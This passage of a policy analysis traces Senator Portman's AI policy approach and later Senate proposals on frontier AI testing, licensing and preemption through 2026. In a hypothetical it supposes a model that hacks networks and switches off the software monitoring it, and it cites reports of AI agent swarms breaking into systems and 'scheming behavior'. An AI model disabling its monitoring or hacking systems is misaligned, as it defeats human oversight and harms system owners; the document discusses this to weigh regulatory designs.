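The assessment only partly satisfies the law. Willis and colleagues judged that they could reliably estimate the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes but not from the other four threats, so they could not provide a dependable figure for total risk, the first item on the law's list. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, credits the assessment to the Department of Homeland Security, but according to the assessment's preface, the results do not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion. The law requires a report from the secretary, which a contractor's study can inform but not replace.

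The response plan is a weaker obligation because the annex has no deadline. The exercise and report that follow it therefore have no fixed dates, and the department can leave all three undone without missing a deadline.

Willis and colleagues called response and recovery planning "not applicable" to AI because a catastrophe could happen in too many undefined ways. This seems too pessimistic. The annex is supposed to prepare for a failed power grid or a collapsed health system, and people would need food and medicine whether the cause was a storm or an AI-assisted cyberattack. According to the assessment itself, AI mostly worsens dangers that governments already have some way of responding to. Such planning would not help against a system that nobody could shut down, but it would be useful in many more likely disasters.

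### Four proposals for 2023

After leaving the Senate, Portman became a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. A policy center named after him at the University of Cincinnati co-hosted a lunch on AI policy in 2025. The university's *Moreno, Landsman discuss AI policy at UC's 1819 Innovation Hub* does not list Portman among the speakers, so the event is not evidence of his views.

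Portman's first AI proposals after leaving office appeared in a 2023 op-ed in The Hill, *Congress must get ahead on AI legislation before it's too late*, which he wrote with Sam Mulopulos, a former senior member of his staff. They expected Congress to spend years debating a comprehensive AI law, and they worried about both inaction in the meantime and rash legislation. They therefore proposed four measures they thought Congress could pass quickly.

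The first part of the proposal was to make clear that civil rights laws apply to decisions by algorithms just as they do to decisions by people. The second was for Congress to give NIST more money to test AI systems, including for bias. The legal protection depends on the testing, because a rejected job applicant can't easily prove discrimination by a system that nobody knows how to test.

The op-ed next argued for resources for NAIRR, the shared computing pool. Besides the usual argument about competitiveness, it made a safety argument that wider access to computing would let more researchers work on making AI trustworthy.

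The third measure was the Deepfake Task Force Act, which Portman had proposed with Peters. Deepfakes are realistic AI-generated images or videos of events that never happened. Under the bill, government and industry would develop standards for provenance, a record of where digital content came from. Such records help honest publishers prove their work is genuine. Unless most authentic material carries them, they do less to expose forgers, who can leave them off. The Homeland Security Committee supported the bill unanimously, and it was almost included in the fiscal year 2023 NDAA. That December, Portman wrote that the committee had approved it twice but that the new Congress had not yet considered it.

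Finally, they wanted a commission on the future of work, modeled on the NSCAI, to recommend ways to create jobs and protect workers' dignity. Many of the NSCAI's ideas became law, but its final report took about two and a half years. On that schedule, the new commission would have reported around 2026, which is slow for a proposal meant to fill the gap before a larger law.

All four are reasonable, and none deals with catastrophe. The op-ed doesn't mention the law on global catastrophic risk that Portman had passed months earlier.

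### The AI policy cycle

Portman's December 2023 statement to the AI Insight Forum is less a list of bills than a method for choosing them. He called it the AI policy cycle:

1. Government promotes innovation, for example by paying for research and computing.
2. It channels the results into productive uses, mainly by finding and safely removing barriers to adoption. He wanted attention on manufacturing, logistics, healthcare and national security, and saw little value in "more targeted cat videos."
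3. It mitigates the harms that come with wider use, without holding back the next round of innovation.

One of his examples was software that reads mammograms. In the first step, researchers with enough computing power build a better model. In the second, policymakers look at what keeps hospitals from using it. In the third, they first ask whether existing law covers the software, which it clearly does, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates medical software. If the agency lacked staff or expertise, Congress would provide them. Congress would write new authority, as narrowly as possible, only if the agency lacked the power it needed.

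The example also shows why the third step needs people who understand testing. Portman wrote that AI reviews mammograms with "99 percent accuracy," but that figure alone doesn't show that the AI can detect cancer. Only about five in a thousand women screened have cancer, so a program that declared every scan clear would be right more than 99% of the time.

He used the framework to argue against a single AI regulator, which he called a "Food and Drug Administration for algorithms." He wrote that AI is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity, with too many uses for one approach to suit them all. In his view, a single regulator would tend to overregulate and would ignore the powers that agencies already have, so anyone proposing new powers should first show how the existing ones fall short.

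Portman left room for exceptions where problems might need tailored rules, such as clarifying who is legally liable when AI causes harm or requiring labels on AI tools. He also allowed that Congress might need structures "to monitor and manage novel risks from the most advanced AI systems." He did not say who would run these structures, which systems they would cover, or whether they could stop a release. When he applied the cycle to national security, his measures against harm were training for military staff and federal buyers, work on deepfakes, and protection of research from foreign governments, none of which involved examining an advanced model.

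### When the danger is in the model

The cycle puts harm last, after people have started using AI for something. That order works for a biased hiring tool or a faulty medical device, but it works less well if a model is dangerous before anyone has put it to use.

Suppose a company trains a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Before release, the model has no customers, so no regulator of hospitals, banks or schools has a reason to look at it. After release, it may power thousands of products, all with the same dangerous ability. The company may also use the model internally, or have it stolen, without ever selling it. Willis and colleagues wrote more generally that it is "hard to imagine safely using unsafely developed AI."

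Portman's own earlier work supports this objection. In the 2021 letter, he asked NSF to study safety separately from particular uses. The AI research law that grew out of his and Heinrich's bill includes a statement by Congress, now in the U.S. Code, that research in fields such as AI may carry risks apparent "as early as the basic research stage." Even the comparison with steam is awkward, because boilers exploded whatever the engines were used for, and in the early twentieth century American states began to regulate how manufacturers built them.

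The best reply is that a model can do little harm without people, equipment or access to other systems. Someone with instructions for a pathogen still has to make it, and Willis and colleagues described turning knowledge into a working weapon as long and difficult. Rules for laboratories and suppliers of biological materials could stop that person whatever model they used, including a stolen or foreign one that no American AI regulator could reach. Willis and colleagues also agreed with Portman that AI's risks vary greatly with how it is used.

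This reply is strong for biological weapons, because they require physical materials, which give governments another place to intervene. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no laboratory and which FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) lists first among the dangers. It is weakest for loss of control, which could begin inside the developer's offices before any agency responsible for a particular use was involved.

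Existing law did give the government one way to learn about the work inside those offices. Five weeks before Portman's statement, President Biden had used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the government. That supports Portman's advice to check existing laws first. But the requirement rested on an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

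Applied strictly, Portman's demand for proof of a gap in the law could block the authority needed to obtain that proof. The best evidence would come from testing advanced models before release, but unless the government can require tests or see their results, it depends on what companies choose to disclose. A limited duty to test and report would avoid this problem and fit his exception for novel risks.

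Portman's framework is a sensible default for most uses of AI, but the most advanced models need the exception he mentioned in a single sentence. Designing that exception is still hard. In 2026 Romanosky and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain how well legal and policy measures work against catastrophic AI harms, and they consulted 24 American experts to find the most promising measures.

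## How the Senate's later work on AI risk compares, 2023–2026

Portman devoted one sentence of his December 2023 statement to rules for the most advanced models. Other senators had already begun writing such rules, and over the next three years they proposed licenses, mandatory tests and audits for the companies that build frontier AI. Another group wanted fewer rules, or wanted to block the ones that states were passing. As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the bills that would require developers to test their models.

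### The forums and the roadmap

Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, ran the AI Insight Forums with Heinrich, Young and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota. They held nine closed meetings between September and December 2023. The heads of the largest technology companies attended the first one. Schumer said everyone there raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, stayed away and complained that the Senate was taking private advice from companies it might need to regulate.

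Conditions favored agreement in principle. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models that year. In May 2024 the four organizers published their conclusions as a nonbinding roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. It called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defense spending on AI, funding for NAIRR, and a review of whether existing laws covered AI, with new laws to fill any gaps. Portman could have endorsed nearly all of it. The organizers went further than he had on one point, asking Senate committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation before a model's release, though they did not suggest an answer.

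### From licenses to compulsory tests

In September 2023, three months before Portman's statement, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, offered a one-page framework that proposed an independent body to license companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. License holders would test models before deployment and report dangerous incidents, and people harmed by AI could sue. The framework set no technical threshold and specified no fines.

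Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, wrote a narrower plan in April 2024 with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. It dealt only with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold President Biden had used in his 2023 order on reporting test results, if they were general-purpose or meant for one of those four fields. Developers would notify the government before training such a model and would need a license to release it. Large sellers of computing hardware would have to know who their customers were. The plan listed several possible regulators, but when the senators turned it into a bill in December 2024, joined by Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, they chose a new office in the Commerce Department. The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired.

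In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill that replaced licensing with testing. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, set up a testing program within 90 days. The bill also uses the 10^26 threshold, though the department could propose a different definition for Congress to approve. The incidents it covers include loss of control, weaponization by adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior" by an AI system, according to CongressDocket. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, as PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists a penalty of at least $1 million a day for refusing.

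The bill's main weakness is that it prohibits deployment only if a developer refuses to cooperate with testing, not if its system fails. The senators evidently wanted to gather evidence before setting standards, which makes the 2025 bill more modest than their 2023 framework. The bill has been in the Commerce Committee since the day they introduced it.

### Voluntary tests, waivers and state laws

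Young and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, preferred voluntary measures in 2024. Their Future of AI Innovation Act, introduced with John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, would have given a permanent legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, a small group at NIST. The institute would have written voluntary standards and tested models that companies chose to submit. The bill placed no duty on companies, so it had no trigger or penalty. The Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

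Ted Cruz of Texas, who became the committee's chairman in 2025, thought too much regulation was the larger danger. His SANDBOX Act of September 2025 would let a company ask the White House science office to waive or modify a federal rule that hindered an AI product. Each waiver would last two years, renewable for up to ten years in total. Applicants would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how they would reduce them. The bill resembles the second step of Portman's policy cycle, removing barriers to useful AI. Cruz's supporters could fairly say that many old rules were written without decision-making software in mind. But Portman wanted agencies to remove barriers safely, using their own expertise, while Cruz would let the White House bypass a reluctant agency.

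Cruz also led the Senate's attempt to stop states from regulating AI. The House had put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into its 2025 budget bill. Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. He and Blackburn agreed to shorten it to five years, but their compromise collapsed. On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of the ban argued that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies most. Opponents answered that Congress was offering no federal protection in exchange.

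That objection continued after the vote. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft combined some federal safety duties with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one critic said the draft takes the floor set by states and "turns it into a federal ceiling." By December the leading frontier AI bills in both chambers had dropped plans to override stronger state laws.

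One AI law that passed in this period, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, fits Portman's method well because Congress found a specific harm that existing federal law handled badly and wrote a specific rule for it. Cruz wrote the act with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and it took effect in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. It regulates people who post the images and sites that host them, but not the makers of image models.

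### The autumn of 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, resigned, saying that people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Share prices of AI companies fell worldwide the following Monday, after several industry leaders called for slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill. Their letter, quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and systems.

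Other senators asked for less. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, called for public hearings with AI developers. Curtis wanted to keep the country's "competitive edge" but said AI must "remain fully under human control," according to KSL's *John Curtis breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations* (2026). That June, he had introduced a bill on children and chatbots with Adam Schiff of California, according to *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), from Schiff's office. Young was worried about AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids and asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers, according to Gold's *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (2026).

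Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, took his position before the September alarm. In a July speech, published by his office as *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership in Major Address* (2026), he called a comprehensive AI rulebook "a fool's errand" and wanted any review to be "swift and light." He made an exception for models with credible biological, cyber or nuclear risks, which he said "demand extraordinary scrutiny." On October 1 he and John Fetterman, the state's Democratic senator, published an op-ed about a voluntary safety accord that AI companies had just reached at the White House. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Senators team up on 'how to regulate AI'* (2026) reported that they called the accord a "positive starting point" and said more would be needed. They wanted national guardrails, age limits for AI use and training for workers.

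For a few weeks, a law looked possible. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a joint bill within a week. Negotiators discussed a "duty of care," under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

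By September 29 the talks had stopped. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that the two parties still disagreed about the bill and that he was "frustrated by that." One obstacle was that President Trump was calling fears of AI a hoax. Another was that Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was outside the negotiations and opposed replacing state laws with a weak federal standard, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

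Cantwell published her own framework on October 7. Under it, NIST would write enforceable standards covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and no covered model could be released until an independent audit showed it met them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out these principles, but they are not a bill.

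After Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, AI became an issue in their choice of a Senate leader. In a letter released on November 19, Senator Hickenlooper asked the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, for a plan on their first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He suggested a select committee on AI and outside evaluation of models. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human direction. Van Hollen promised in reply to make independent evaluation mandatory and developers liable, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. Schiff went furthest in legislation, introducing the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

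None of this guarantees a law. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold 56 seats at most, so they would need at least four Republicans. For now the executive branch is moving faster than Congress. Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that Trump signed an order in mid-2026 for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A White House task force has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Schiff's licensing plan as close to what the administration already does in practice. But a later president could drop these arrangements as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's.

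### Portman and three later proposals

| | Portman's policy cycle, 2023 | Romney and colleagues, 2024 | Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Cruz's SANDBOX Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies, under the laws for each use | Frontier developers and large sellers of computing hardware | Frontier developers | Only companies that seek a waiver |
| Harm addressed | Harm from particular uses | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats | Loss of control, weaponization, attacks on infrastructure and other harms | Risks created by waiving a rule |
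| Check before or after release | Depends on the use | Before | Before, but with no pass mark | Before a waiver, with no test of the model |
| Role of China | A reason to fund and protect research | A rival that could exploit American models | One of the adversaries that could weaponize a model | A reason to lighten rules |

The proposals look more different when applied to the same case. Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model with three times the threshold amount of computing. The company's own tests show that the model can break into poorly defended networks without help. In a few trials, the model also switched off the software monitoring it.

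Portman's framework would place no requirements on the model itself. The FDA would review a medical product built on it, and anyone who used it to hack a bank would be breaking existing law. NIST could test the model if the company agreed. Portman surely meant his exception for novel risks to cover a case like this, but he set out no procedure for applying it. The 2024 bill from Young and Cantwell would improve the available testing, but the company could still skip it. Cruz's bill would not add a test either, and under it the company might ask for relief from a rule that slowed its product down.

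Under Romney's plan, the government would have known about the model before training began. The company would have needed a license to release it, and the network attacks would have been an obvious reason to refuse one or attach conditions. It is less clear how the plan would have treated the disabled monitoring, since loss of control was not among the four threats it covered.

The Hawley-Blumenthal program would cover both problems. The Energy Department could examine the model and run classified tests, and Congress would have better evidence for writing rules. But if the company cooperated fully, it could release the model even if the test results were terrible. If it refused to cooperate and released the model anyway, it would be fined at least $365 million over a year. Cantwell's framework is stricter because a failed audit would stop the release, as a refusal would under Schiff's bill.

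A check at release also misses any earlier use of the model inside the company. Romney's proposed notice before training would at least alert officials. A House draft, the SAFE AI Act, would deal with this directly by placing government evaluators inside companies and testing models before internal use, according to Hashim and colleagues, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

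### One rival, two conclusions

Like Portman, senators on both sides of this argument believe that losing the lead in AI to China would be dangerous, but they disagree about what would cause the loss.

Opponents of new rules worry mainly about delay. They argue that a three-month review of each new model could use up much of the American lead, and that Chinese developers would not wait. At a May 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race," Cruz credited light regulation in the 1990s for America's success with the internet and cited Europe as a warning. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China."

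Supporters of regulation point out that a dangerous American model can also help China. If its developer secures it badly, Chinese spies can steal it, and American money will have funded China's progress. Romney's group put this concern into the name of its bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. Cantwell adds the commercial argument that America can lead by building systems that are safer as well as more capable. Portman and Heinrich had made a similar argument in their 2021 letter. McCormick and Fetterman compare AI to a car, which needs a brake and seat belts as well as a gas pedal.

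The strength of the race argument depends on how long a review takes and how many models it covers. Johnson's objection is a good one against a moratorium, but none of the Senate bills described here would impose one. Hickenlooper's possible ban on recursive self-improvement comes closest, and the race argument is strong there because a country that automated AI research first could pull ahead quickly. The argument is much weaker against a few weeks of testing for a handful of models a year. China also requires security assessments of many public chatbots before launch, mostly to control political content, so American companies would not be the only ones facing a check. Supporters of testing should say how many weeks they have in mind, but they rarely do.

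The AI race is also an argument for slowing China down, a policy that requires no safety testing. McCormick wants to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through cloud services, and Van Hollen wants stronger export controls. Portman's statement did not mention chip controls.

### What changed, and what Portman's critics would still dispute

ChatGPT appeared five weeks before Portman left the Senate, so it would be unfair to fault his bills of 2019 to 2022 for not including tests of language models that hardly anyone in Congress had used.

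His colleagues' later record supports this allowance, showing that what a senator thought sufficient in 2022 is a poor guide to what that senator would accept now. Of the four senators who introduced the voluntary testing bill in 2024, Cantwell now wants mandatory audits. Blackburn has written a draft, and its table of contents on her office's website lists an advanced AI evaluation program, an "obligation to participate" and penalties. Hickenlooper is willing to consider banning a whole line of research. Only Young has stayed closer to asking for talks. Politics explains some of the change, since Democrats lost the White House and AI companies began asking for rules. But the models also became far more capable, and AI agents broke into real systems.

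Timing does not fully explain the difference, though. When Portman argued against a single AI regulator in December 2023, GPT-4 had been public for nine months, and Hawley and Blumenthal had already looked at the same technology and proposed a licensing body. They disagreed with Portman about the burden of proof. He demanded proof of a legal gap first, and they would not wait for it. Their 2025 bill is largely a way to collect that proof.

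The Senate's later proposals have moved closer to Portman's view of who should regulate AI. The 2025 bill would give the work to an existing department with relevant laboratories, which fits his preference for using existing agencies. The office doing the work would examine only a few frontier models, so its role would be much narrower than that of the all-purpose regulator he opposed.

McCormick's position shows that a senator can support stricter checks while keeping most of Portman's approach. He rejects a general rulebook, wants to outbuild China and trusts industry to help write standards, but he also asks for intense scrutiny of a few dangerous models. He has specified part of the exception that Portman left open. His list covers only biological, cyber and nuclear risks, while Hawley, Blumenthal and Cantwell also include the risk of people losing control of the system.
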